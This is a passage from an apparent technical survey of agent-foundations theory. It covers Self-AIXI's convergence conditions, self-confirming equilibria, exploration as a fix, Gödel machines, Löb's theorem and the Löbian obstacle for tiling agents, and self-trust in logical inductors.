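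The shortfall of policy π at history h is V*(h) − V(π, h). The condition requires that, on average, the largest expected shortfall any action can lead to at the next step is at most 1+α times the one that follows the agent's own action, for some α with 1+α < 1/γ. At γ = 0.9, the worst action may lead to a shortfall at most about 11% larger. If the condition holds and the agent's one-step errors average less than β, its total shortfall is less than β/(1 − γ(1+α)). With α = 0, this is the earlier bound for nearly self-consistent policies. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except with some exotic classes of environments.

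The proof starts from the self-model learning to forecast πS. The values of ζ and πS therefore converge along the agent's actual path, so no single action can improve much on ζ. The condition then implies that no policy can improve much on ζ either.

One line of the proof equates V(πS, h), the value of following πS forever, with the maximum of Q(ζ, h, a), the value of following πS for one step and the self-model from then on. These differ in the workshop example, where the maximum of Q is 10.8 but V(πS, h) is 0.8 × 18 = 14.4, because the machine will in fact always use the tool. The proof still holds because it needs only two inequalities. V(πS, h) is at least the maximum of Q(ζ, h, a), since πS is a policy improvement on ζ, and that maximum is at least V(ζ, h).

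### A door that needs two pushes

The real weakness is the condition. Suppose a door is stuck. A first push gives a reward of −0.1 and loosens the door, and a second push immediately afterwards opens it and gives a reward of 1. If the agent doesn't push again immediately, it loses the chance to open the door. Waiting gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so pushing twice is worth −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8.

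The agent knows all this, but its self-model mixes two policies. Finisher has weight 0.05 and Quitter has weight 0.95. Neither ever pushes a stuck door, but Finisher would push a loose one and Quitter would not. With these weights, a first push appears to be worth

−0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.055

Waiting is worth 0, so the agent waits. Both policies predict this, so their weights stay the same. The agent therefore faces the same calculation at every step and never pushes.

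If somebody else loosened the door, the agent would push it at once, because that earns 1. The agent is therefore exactly Finisher. Its self-model contains the truth, as the theorem requires, and predicts with certainty every action the agent takes. The self-model is wrong only about a situation that the agent never enters, but because of that error the agent earns 0.8 less than it could.

Game theorists call this pattern a **self-confirming equilibrium**, in which players respond optimally to beliefs that fit everything they observe but may be wrong about what they never observe. Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium is similar. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, it requires each player's beliefs to be right along the path of play but allows them to be wrong elsewhere. In repeated games with known payoffs, such errors do little harm, since some Nash equilibrium always produces the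 same play. In general environments they can do lasting harm, as they did to the Matching Pennies players who never experimented. Unlike AIXI, which would open the door immediately, Self-AIXI can get stuck this way even when it is alone and knows its environment perfectly, because its error is about itself.

Wyeth criticises the theorem because Catt and colleagues give no example of a class of policies that contains πS, and because the sensible off-policy condition "essentially assumes the conclusion". In his example of a swimmer who stays on the shore, the condition amounts to the swimmer knowing that they would swim if they jumped in, without ever having done so.

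The door example supports his claim. The proof applies the condition to the self-model's shortfall, which is the best possible value minus the self-model's value. While the agent waits, the shortfall is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. After a first push it is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, which is 19% larger and exceeds the 11% limit. The condition would hold only if the self-model gave the second push a probability above 1/9, in which case the agent would push anyway.

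As Catt and colleagues word it, the condition applies to πS rather than to the self-model. The door example satisfies this version, because the agent would finish the job after a first push and its own shortfall at that point is 0. But the agent never pushes, so this version of the condition is too weak to support the theorem.

Two further results in the paper rely on similar assumptions. The first extends convergence to values in the true environment, provided that ξ also becomes accurate about what would happen if AIXI were acting. The second is that if some policies can learn to be optimal in every environment on the list, Self-AIXI can too, provided that its self-model is already worth almost as much as those policies after every history. That condition fails at the door because of Quitter's weight. Catt and colleagues had not yet found an interesting case in which all the second result's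 assumptions hold.

Planning a few steps ahead helps, but the same problem can recur when the door needs more pushes. Meulemans and colleagues define planners that choose the best next k actions and use the self-model to predict the actions after that. A two-step planner opens the door. If the door needs three pushes, with a reward of −0.1 for each of the first two, a two-step planner with the same self-model values the attempt at −0.1 − 0.09 + 0.81 × 0.05, or about −0.15, and waits. Meulemans and colleagues argue that once the self-model has learned to predict k-step planning, the agent has an effective horizon of 2k steps, which then keeps growing. They prove convergence to full planning under additional assumptions. At the three-push door, the horizon never starts to grow because the agent has no successful attempt to learn from.

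### The experiments

Catt and colleagues tested a practical version of Self-AIXI against an AIXI approximation by Joel Veness and colleagues. Both programs learn a model of the environment and estimate action values by simulating 500 possible futures per step. In the later part of each simulation, the AIXI approximation picks actions at random, while the Self-AIXI program uses a learned self-model to pick them. Each program ran once in each of five small environments for 10,000 steps. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

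| Environment | AIXI approximation | Self-AIXI approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

The self-model clearly helped in the first three. Catt and colleagues found no significant difference in the other two, which are easier. The AIXI approximation can also reach the best performance in the first three given more data and computing time, so the gain is in speed.

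These results provide little evidence about the theorem. Both programs still search several steps ahead, so the experiment tests a self-model as a guide to planning, not as a substitute for it. Both also start by acting at random in one step out of five, a rate that falls by 0.1% per step. Each run therefore includes about 200 random actions, whereas the agent at the door takes none.

### Exploration as a repair

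Kim and Lee define a version of Self-AIXI that takes the highest-scoring action with probability 1−τ and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all actions. They prove that this agent is near-optimal without the sensible off-policy condition, assuming only that its mixtures contain the true environment and its own policy.

To see how this helps, suppose the agent meets a long row of doors, spends two steps at each, and has τ = 0.1. With two actions available, each has a probability of at least 0.05. Finisher now pushes a loose door 95% of the time and Quitter 5%, and both push a stuck door 5% of the time. With the old weights, the forecast for a second push is 0.095, and a first push still looks slightly bad, at about −0.015. But the agent will eventually push a stuck door by accident, and it will then almost certainly push again. Finisher made that second push 19 times as likely as Quitter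 did, so their weights become equal. At the next door the forecast is 0.5, pushing is worth 0.35, and the agent pushes on purpose. (A complete self-model would also have to contain the policy it ends up with, which pushes stuck doors too.)

For the proof, scale all values to lie between 0 and 1. Let G(h) be the total gap, V*(h) − V(π, h), and let g(h) be the one-step gap, the amount by which the best Q(π, h, a) exceeds V(π, h). Kim and Lee show that

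G(h) ≤ g(h) + γ · E[ G(hae) ]

where a is the action whose value under the best policy exceeds its value under π by the most. For any given action, those two values differ only in what comes afterwards, which gives the second term. Applying the inequality again to the G on the right, and so on for L steps, gives

G(h) ≤ γᴸ + Σ γˡ · E[ g after l steps ], for l from 0 to L−1

The first term vanishes as L grows. The rest contains only one-step gaps, but they lie along a path of deviations that the agent might never choose.

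Exploration ensures that the agent tries deviations, because it takes any particular sequence of L actions with probability at least (τ/|A|)^L, where |A| is the number of actions. The agent's forecasts become accurate on the histories that occur, so they cannot stay badly wrong after a deviation that occurs at a known minimum rate. With τ = 0.1 and two actions, a two-step deviation has probability at least 1 in 400, so the error after it is at most on the order of 400 times the average error. For any fixed L, this bound still tends to 0.

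The loss from the random actions themselves does not shrink over time. Kim and Lee bound it at 2τ per one-step gap, so the discounted gaps sum to at most 2τ/(1−γ), and the agent is only ε-optimal in the long run. To bring this bound down to 0.01 at γ = 0.9, τ has to be 0.0005, or one random action in 2,000 steps. The guaranteed probability of a two-step deviation then falls to 1 in 16 million, so a tighter guarantee may take far longer to apply. The proof does not cover exploration that fades to zero, which would remove the loss, because its bound on the forecasting errors divides by powers of τ.

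Exploration can also be fatal, since a swimmer that sometimes acts at random will sometimes jump in and drown. Kim and Lee's guarantee compares the agent with the best policy available from its current history onwards, so a drowned swimmer meets the standard because no policy could earn it more. Catt and colleagues had avoided the strictest standards of long-run optimality partly for this reason, citing earlier work in which agents that meet them are certain to die.

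Exploration can come from faulty hardware instead. Wyeth considers a robot whose chosen action always has some fixed chance of being replaced by any other. If the robot's model covers both its own policy and the faults, its estimates of every action's value become accurate, and it eventually takes nearly the best action whenever no fault occurs.

A record of another agent's behaviour can mislead even an agent that explores. Kim and Lee prove this for AIQI, their agent that has no model of the environment. In a simple case of their construction, pressing button 1 twice earns 1, pressing it once and then another button earns nothing, and starting with any other button earns 0.2. The record comes from a policy that, after pressing button 1, presses it again only 10% of the time. AIQI learns from it that starting with button 1 earns 0.1 on average, so it prefers to start with another button and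 earn 0.2, although it could earn 1 by pressing button 1 twice.

### A self-model that contains the agent

All these results assume that πS is one of the policies in its own self-model, which is hard to arrange. Catt and colleagues point out that the mixture ξ is easy to add to its own list of environments, because mixing ξ with itself gives ξ again. ζ can be added to the list of policies in the same way, but πS cannot, because adding πS changes ζ, which changes the action values, which may change πS. Listing every computable policy does not work either, for the same reason that this class failed to solve the grain-of-truth problem.

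Wyeth and colleagues solve this with the class they used for the grain-of-truth problem, which contains every policy that a randomised program can compute with the help of a reflective oracle. The agent's self-model, ζ, is the policy in that class that previously served as a player's belief about the other players. If programs can approximate the forecasts of ξ, a program with the oracle can find a best action under ζ and ξ by the method those players used. This program computes πS, so πS is in the class.

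Their first theorem lets ξ be any suitable mixture that programs can approximate without the oracle. No program can list all the environments of this kind, so ξ cannot simply be a mixture of all of them. Their second theorem removes this limitation by giving the environments access to the same oracle as the policies.

This answers Wyeth's first criticism but not his second. Wyeth and colleagues leave the sensible off-policy condition unchanged and note that nobody has shown it to hold for any pair of classes. But Kim and Lee's exploration fits the construction well. A program that can toss coins can also take random actions, so the list includes the exploring agent too, and their proof allows random tie-breaking.

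### Is an action evidence about later actions?

When the agent at the door scores a push, it could forecast its next action with its current weights or with the weights it would have after seeing itself push. Catt and colleagues are inconsistent about which to use. One of their formulas uses the current weights, as the door calculation did, but the rest of their paper suggests updating them. Wyeth, both alone and with colleagues, takes updating to be the intention. Wyeth and colleagues write that Self-AIXI would be a kind of one-step causal decision theorist without updating, and is an evidential one with it.

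An agent can escape this trap by updating its weights on the action it is considering. Suppose Quitter has weight 0.9, Finisher has 0.05, and a third policy, Starter, which pushes at the first step and then pushes again, also has 0.05. An agent that forecasts with its current weights gives a second push probability 0.1, so a first push is worth −0.01. The agent waits, which rules out Starter, and it never pushes after that. An agent that updates reasons that only Starter would push at the first step, so if it pushes, it must be Starter and will push again. A first push is then worth 0.8, and the agent opens the door.

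Updating can also create the trap. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it is Finisher, which never pushes a stuck door, and gives 1% to Dabbler, which occasionally pushes one and never follows up. If the agent evaluates a first push with its present weights, the push is worth 0.79 and the agent pushes. If it updates on the push, it rules out Finisher and concludes that it must be Dabbler. The push is then worth −0.1, so the agent waits forever. Finisher also waits forever, so the agent's belief that it is Finisher turns out to be correct. The agent would still wait if it were 99.9999% sure that it was Finisher.

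Wyeth proposed a theorem to replace Catt and colleagues'. It states that an agent is nearly optimal if it assigns a high enough probability to its true policy and environment together. He later marked the proof as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take, and wrote that he no longer thought the theorem was true as stated. Dabbler is an example of how it fails. Wyeth suggests that cooperative oracles, which would pick a good fixed point among several, might repair the theorem.

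Neither rule is therefore safe by itself. The policy-improvement argument favours updating, because V(ζ, hae) is the value of the self-model after it is updated on action a. But updating requires the self-model to give every action some probability. Finisher and Quitter both give a first push zero probability, so together they provide no updated forecast after one. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a **grain of uncertainty**, a positive probability for every possible history.

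In Self-AIXI, an action is evidence only about the agent's policy, because only percepts change the weights on environments. Wyeth proposes self-reflective AIXI, which instead uses a single mixture over whole sequences of actions and percepts, built with a reflective oracle. He shows that this difference matters less than it seems to, because each kind of belief gives the other a positive weight. With enough evidence, Self-AIXI can approximately learn that its actions and its surroundings are connected, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that they are not.

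### Agents that resemble each other

The connection matters most when the environment contains similar agents. The agents in Meulemans et al. assign weights to universes, each made up of a policy for the agent and an environment that may contain other agents. If the prior treats the policy and environment as independent, the one-step planner behaves like Self-AIXI. Otherwise, the agent's action can also change its prediction of what others are doing at the same moment.

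They illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player cares only about the current round. A player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Two identical agents play without knowing they are identical. Each assigns prior probability c to the other being an exact copy of itself, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same prior over deterministic policies.

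Let c be the agent's prior probability that its opponent is a copy, and let q be the probability that an independent opponent cooperates. In the first round, cooperating is worth 2c + 2(1−c)q and defecting is worth 1 + 2(1−c)q, so the agent cooperates exactly when c is above one half, whatever q is. If c is lower, both agents defect. But copies always choose the same action, so each round of mutual defection is evidence that the agents are copies. Let m be the prior probability that a policy drawn at random would have defected in every round so far. Once c exceeds m/(1+m), each agent's updated probability that the other is a copy is above one half, and both cooperate from then on. With c = 0.2, this happens once m falls below 0.25. If m never falls that far, they defect forever.

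Meulemans and colleagues call such an outcome a **subjective embedded equilibrium**. Each agent treats its own action as evidence about the others, follows a policy that is a best response to its beliefs, and correctly predicts the actual course of play. They prove that agents that plan fully get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games, provided their beliefs contain a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. In an exact equilibrium, an agent may be certain that it will never take some action, in which case its beliefs about that action are the limit of beliefs that give the action a small probability.

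Like Kalai and Lehrer's definition, this one allows errors about actions that nobody takes, and both permanent defection and permanent cooperation can satisfy it. Which of these outcomes two copies of an agent reach depends on c. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high value of c on grounds of simplicity, because the description of a universe with two copies of one agent is about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity.

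## Agents that must prove a successor is good

The agents described so far judge a successor by calculating or estimating its value. Estimates can be wrong, as they were for the agent at the stuck door, and an agent may be unable to undo a bad change to itself. A more cautious agent would change itself only after proving that the change is an improvement.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes an agent of this kind. Its initial program has two parts. One part deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the utility function and whatever the designer knows about the environment. The machine rewrites itself as soon as it has proved a **target theorem**:

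u(switch to the new program now) > u(do not switch now)

Here u is the expected utility over the rest of the machine's life, taking into account the time it spends computing. If the machine doesn't switch, it goes on searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of any rewrite it would find later.

Suppose the workshop machine is using its old tool and finds a rewrite worth 15. If its search would find Buyer at the next step, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false and a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. When the machine finds Buyer, switching is worth 18 and waiting is worth at most 17.2, so it may switch.

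Schmidhuber's **global optimality theorem** generalises this. Any rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another one, so the machine never makes a small improvement when continuing to search would be better.

This optimality is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial proof searcher. A rewrite can be optimal in this sense even if there is a better one that the searcher would never find, and a false axiom about the environment can let the machine prove that a harmful rewrite is good. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the theorem needs a slightly stronger assumption, because a consistent system can still prove false statements. The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments no target theorem is provable, and that the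 machine has to ignore any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove.

A new program may also rewrite itself. According to Schmidhuber, a proof of a target theorem covers all these later changes at once. The machine must therefore be able to prove theorems about what its successors will prove.

### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so numbers can stand for them, and PA can express the sentence "PA proves φ", written □φ. The notation PA ⊢ φ makes the same claim from outside the system. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states Löb's theorem as follows:

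if PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ

In words, PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only if it can prove φ. When φ is 0 = 1, the theorem implies that PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The same holds for stronger systems whose axioms a program can list, such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ", or □ψ → φ.

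1. If ψ is provable, so is □ψ → φ. It is then also provable that ψ is provable, so φ is provable. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, which gives □ψ → □φ.
2. By assumption, PA proves □φ → φ. It therefore proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ.
3. Since PA proves ψ, it also proves □ψ, and so it proves φ.

This works because provability has three properties: anything provable is provably provable, PA can prove that this is so, and if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief share these properties and become inconsistent once agents can form self-referential sentences. It proposes logics that drop one of the properties.

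### The Löbian obstacle

Vladimir Slepnev's post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* shows how the theorem limits an agent's choice of successor. A program must answer either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program as its successor. A program is a winner if it and every program in every chain of successors starting from it say yes to chocolate. The program can consult an oracle that reports what PA can prove, which sets aside limits on computation.

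Let Prover be the program that says yes to chocolate and accepts Y exactly when PA proves that Y is a winner. If everything PA proves is true, Prover is a winner. But it rejects itself:

1. Suppose PA proves that Prover is a winner.
2. Winners accept only winners, and Prover accepts Y whenever PA proves that Y is a winner. So for every program Y, PA proves "if PA proves that Y is a winner, then Y is a winner".
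3. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that every program is a winner, including one that refuses chocolate.
4. PA also proves that this last program is not a winner, so PA is inconsistent.

So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that Prover is a winner. Prover also rejects a faster version of itself that uses the same rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the **Löbian obstacle** in a 2013 draft on **tiling agents**. These agents approve successors similar to themselves, so the same design repeats like a tile.

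Fallenstein and Soares find the same obstacle for an agent that compares expected utilities. The agent has a fallback policy, which gives a default action for each observation o. An untrusted program, the suggester, can propose a different action a together with a proof, in a formal system T, that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback action)

where EU is expected utility. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. Otherwise, it takes the fallback action. So if T proves only true statements, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy.

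Suppose the suggester proposes that the agent replace itself with a successor of the same design. T easily proves that the successor will either take its own fallback action or have a proof that another action is at least as good. To conclude that the successor will do at least as well as its fallback, T must also prove that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that *every* action is at least as good as the fallback action, which would make the fallback the worst of all policies.

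The obstacle arises because the agent does not know what its successor will do. If the agent could work out the successor's action in every situation, it could check each action without trusting any of the successor's proofs. But this rules out successors that can solve problems the agent cannot, which are the main reason to build a successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that successors have to be more capable for the change to be worthwhile.

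*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* questions the value of proofs in this setting. It argues that an agent has to assume probabilities for what its environment will do, so proofs about the environment are no more reliable than statistical calculations. Fallenstein and Soares concede that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect self-improving systems to use it to gain high confidence about their successors' source code.

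### Why Gödel machines face the same problem

Fallenstein and Soares point out that a Gödel machine is essentially their kind of agent, with remaining the same Gödel machine as its fallback. It cannot approve a successor that relies on the same axioms, because it cannot prove that those axioms are consistent.

The machine also cannot prove that a given rewrite is strictly better than its fallback of carrying on, because it cannot rule out that its axioms are inconsistent. If they were, it could prove anything, and by luck it might prove a target theorem for the best possible rewrite. The right-hand side of the target theorem includes everything the machine might do later, which makes each rewrite globally optimal but also makes the theorem hard to prove.

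In some cases, the machine can prove the target theorem without trusting its own axioms. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the most rewarding behaviour is to press a lever repeatedly, but the initial program begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. A rewrite that starts pressing immediately earns the maximum at every step, so continuing with the initial program could not be better, even if the machine then found a lucky proof.

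### Ever weaker systems

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent is left with T₀ and cannot use this argument again.

Starting with a higher n only postpones the last rewrite. An agent whose system contains all the Tₙ can approve a successor that uses T₃₆₅₀, which is enough for ten years of daily rewrites, but the number then drops with each rewrite. The last agent can still do ordinary mathematics, because it has all of ZFC, and has lost only the ability to approve another successor of its own design.

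### The procrastination paradox

We could instead let the agent trust its own proof system completely, by adding the axiom that whatever T proves is true to T itself. By Löb's theorem, the resulting system is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show what can go wrong with an agent that wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. Action 1 presses it, and action 0 does nothing and leaves the agent in the same situation at the next step. The fallback is to press. If s is the action that the agent will take at the next step, then

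EU(1) = 1

EU(0) = EU(s)

To justify doing nothing, the suggester needs a proof that EU(0) ≥ EU(1):

1. At the next step, the agent will either take the fallback action or have a proof in T that EU(s) ≥ EU(1).
2. If it takes the fallback action, s is 1 and EU(s) = 1.
3. If it has a proof, EU(s) ≥ 1, because whatever T proves is true.
4. Either way, EU(0) = EU(s) ≥ 1 = EU(1).

The agent accepts this proof and does nothing. At each later step it faces the same choice and accepts the same proof, so it never presses the button. Since s is always 0, the second equation becomes EU(0) = EU(0), which any number satisfies. The undiscounted value equation for the button had a similar defect.

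If the agent discounted the future, waiting would be worth γ · EU(s), and step 4 would show only that waiting is worth at least γ. Discounting therefore blocks the argument, but the trust axiom still makes T inconsistent.

An agent that uses plain ZFC presses the button, because it cannot carry out step 3. Fallenstein and Soares say the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC avoids the paradox, and warn that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. They also report that an earlier system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which used probabilities to avoid the obstacle, had almost the same paradox.

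### Trusting proofs about failures

In a more promising solution, an agent trusts its successor only about a certain kind of statement. Benja Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of systems, T₁, T₂, T₃, …, all of which prove only true statements. Each system can prove that any statement the next one proves is true, provided the statement has the form "for every time t, a certain check succeeds", where a program can carry out the check for any given t. "The machine never destroys the world" has this form if a program can simulate the world up to any given time. "Someone eventually presses the button" does not, because no amount of waiting could show that it is false.

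Agents that use these systems can keep approving successors forever. Fallenstein and Soares apply the idea to discounted utilities. A comparison of two discounted totals has the right form because, after enough steps, the rest of the future can barely change either total.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft also describes a method called parametric polymorphism, which lets every agent use the same system. The system includes a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, with this axiom for every statement φ about κ:

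if κ > 0 and the system proves φ(κ), then φ(κ−1) is true

An agent accepts a successor if it can prove that the world will stay safe for the next κ steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is above 0, the agent checks directly that the first step is safe. The successor will act only if it has proved that its choice is safe for κ steps, so the axiom implies that the choice is safe for κ−1 steps. Adding the first step gives κ safe steps in total.

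The system is consistent. When κ is 0, the axiom holds trivially, so everything the system proves is true for κ = 0. This makes the axiom hold for κ = 1, so everything the system proves is also true for κ = 1, and so on. This argument, made from outside the system, shows that the agents are safe for any number of steps. But none of them can prove that κ is above 0, because the system would then prove its own consistency.

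In the online discussion *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, one participant addresses the worry that some agent in the chain will discover that κ is too small and be unable to build a successor. The participant replies that the agents never discover anything about κ and can always approve successors like themselves. The participant also says that this line of research so far covers only agents that reach a fixed standard or improve on a fallback, not agents that maximise. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) extends the results about fallbacks to environments described by certain networks of causes and effects.

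*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), by Nik Weaver, calls two constructions of this kind clever but says they have "a nonstandard flavor". It suggests instead letting the successor prove theorems but not act on them, so that the first agent no longer has to vouch in advance for every action the successor might take. The drawback is that the agent then has an assistant rather than a successor.

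### Successors that are no worse

Löb's theorem can also help agents trust each other. Levine describes FairBot, a program that cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma exactly when PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it. Suppose two FairBots play each other, and let φ be the statement that both cooperate. If PA proves φ, each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates. PA can prove this implication, □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ, and both cooperate.

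Slepnev tried to apply this idea to successors. His first attempt, X, accepts chocolate, and accepts a successor Y if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X accepts itself, because the statement is trivial when Y is X. But it also accepts every other program. If PA proves the statement for some Y, then X accepts Y. Winners accept only winners, so if X is a winner, Y is too, and the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves the statement for every Y, including programs that refuse chocolate.

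His repair counts the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses, and so on. X now accepts Y if PA proves that, for every n, if X cannot lose in n steps, then neither can Y. X still accepts itself, but the harmful argument no longer works, because if X accepts Y and X cannot lose in n steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose in n−1 steps, and the argument needs n.

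X is a winner if everything PA proves is true. It cannot lose in one step, because it says yes to chocolate. No successor it accepts can lose in one step either, so X cannot lose in two, and so on. But X proves only that its successor is no worse than itself, not that the successor is a winner, and this is useful only if X was good to begin with.

Real programs can search only for proofs up to some length, k. Andrew Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem, which implies that two length-limited FairBots cooperate once k is large enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that the bounded theorem holds under weaker assumptions about how long a proof must be to verify another proof. Levine lists the required size of k as an open problem. The bounded theorem also means that limiting proof length doesn't remove the obstacle for an agent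 choosing a successor. If a system could prove, for all large k at once, that proofs of length k are trustworthy, it could again prove false statements.

### Proving that a proof will exist

In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), James Payor proposes a different change to Prover. He defines a program as good if it says yes to chocolate and PA can prove that every successor it accepts is good. The new program accepts Y exactly when PA proves that Y is good. For this program to be good itself, the following must hold for every Y:

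if PA proves that Y is good, then PA proves that Y is good

This is trivially true, so the program accepts itself. It only has to prove that there will be a proof for each later successor, not that those proofs will be correct. An outside observer who trusts PA can conclude that the whole chain will say yes to chocolate. The program also accepts Prover, even though Prover rejects itself.

The definition of "good" refers to itself, so a commenter worried that it might have several solutions. The commenter later withdrew this worry because Löb's theorem implies that all solutions are provably equivalent. PA proves that if two solutions provably agree in PA, then they do agree, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that they agree.

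Payor calls the method brittle. An agent using it rejects a program that accepts Y when PA proves that PA can prove Y is good, even though this program is safe if everything PA proves is true. To accept the program, the agent would have to know that a proof exists when PA proves that it does, which again requires trust in PA.

No computable test can accept all good successors and reject all bad ones. Moser and colleagues prove this with a candidate that runs the test on itself, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected. A test that never accepts a bad successor must therefore reject this candidate, which makes it good. The result also holds for tests that use randomness and are wrong at most a third of the time. No program can find an improvement in every source of proposals that contains one. These limits do not stop an agent from accepting some good successors, or itself. Likewise,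 *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the Löbian obstacle rules out full certification of a successor but not self-improvement.

### Self-trust with probabilities

Löb's theorem concerns statements that a system proves with certainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The program treats each probability as the price of a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. It sets its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits with limited losses, using a strategy that is fast to compute. A program that meets this condition is called a **logical inductor**.

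Logical inductors trust their own future beliefs. For a later day m, the self-trust theorem says roughly that

Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) > p) ≥ p, approximately

where Pₙ is the inductor's probability on day n and the error shrinks to zero as n grows. So if the inductor learns that it will later assign φ a probability above 90%, it already considers φ at least about 90% likely.

Inductors have self-trust because a trader could exploit one that lacked it. Suppose an inductor gives probability 0.5 to the price of φ being above 0.9 tomorrow, but only 0.3 to φ being true and its price being above 0.9 tomorrow. A trader can buy one share of the combined statement for 0.30 and sell 0.9 shares of "the price will be above 0.9" for 0.45, keeping 0.15. If tomorrow's price is not above 0.9, both bets are worthless. If it is, the trader can sell the combined share for more than 0.9, which covers the 0.9 it owes.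 An inductor that kept making this mistake would lose without limit.

An agent can accurately predict its average future probabilities and still have no reason to trust them. Suppose it gives φ probability 0.5 but is certain that tomorrow it will give φ probability 1 if φ is false and 0 if φ is true. Its expected probability for tomorrow is still 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) uses this example to explain why self-trust needs a separate theorem.

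The theorem also limits how precisely the inductor can refer to its future prices. For example, the sentence "This sentence's price tomorrow will not be above 0.5" is false if that price is above 0.5, so trusting the price would be a mistake. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one, so that a price slightly above p counts only in part. A reflective oracle similarly avoids contradiction by randomising at the threshold.

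An agent using this approach gives up any guarantee at a particular time. A logical inductor can wrongly become certain of a statement. It eventually corrects such errors, but that may be too late if the agent has already handed control to a bad successor. The theorem is also about beliefs and doesn't determine which successor an agent should choose.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that programs that make estimates from heuristic arguments might be able to trust themselves, since Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to them. The suggestion is tentative because nobody has yet worked out in detail how such a program would operate.

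### Trusting a choice before knowing it

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to agents that maximise expected utility. In the paper, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two may be the same agent at different times. The agents use updateless decision theory, which judges an action by what the agent would have wanted to commit to before observing anything.

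Self-trust is easy to prove if the agent chooses its whole policy at once and utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any chain of successors, there is then a non-modifying policy that behaves the same way and so has equal value. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a choice it has not already made.

They want results that follow what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent must be able to trust a successor without predicting its actions. They therefore turn to an agent that chooses one action at a time. Such an agent can have good reason to distrust itself. In the matching problem with a forgotten earlier choice, for example, it chooses B if it thinks its other self will choose B with probability above 2/3, but it would rather modify its other self so that both choose A.

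Their main theorem assumes that the agent doesn't expect coordination problems of this kind and that each modification forces a single later action. It also assumes "faith in joint argmax". Suppose the agent could force its later self to take an action that it values at 8. It doesn't know what its later self would choose if left alone, but it knows that the choice would be the one with the highest expected utility. Under this assumption, the agent values that unknown choice at 8 or more, so it gains nothing by forcing the action.

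Demski and colleagues admit that this assumption is strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, works out what happens when the assumption is only approximately true. If the agent values the unknown choice at 7.9, a modification can seem at most 0.1 better than leaving its later self alone. The error carries over without growing, but the agent can come to trust itself fully only if the error shrinks to zero for all possible modifications at once as the agent learns.

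Logical inductors are a natural candidate for an agent that learns to trust itself in this way, but Demski and colleagues find that logical induction does not yet support a suitable version of updateless decision theory. An inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, so following commitments based on them makes little sense. An inductor also assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences at any time, and a sentence describing its complete future beliefs is too long to be among them. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that solves the second problem, but Demski and colleagues only conjecture that, with some further conditions, it will lead to a more realistic theorem about self-trust.

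## Agents that choose successors imperfectly or by testing

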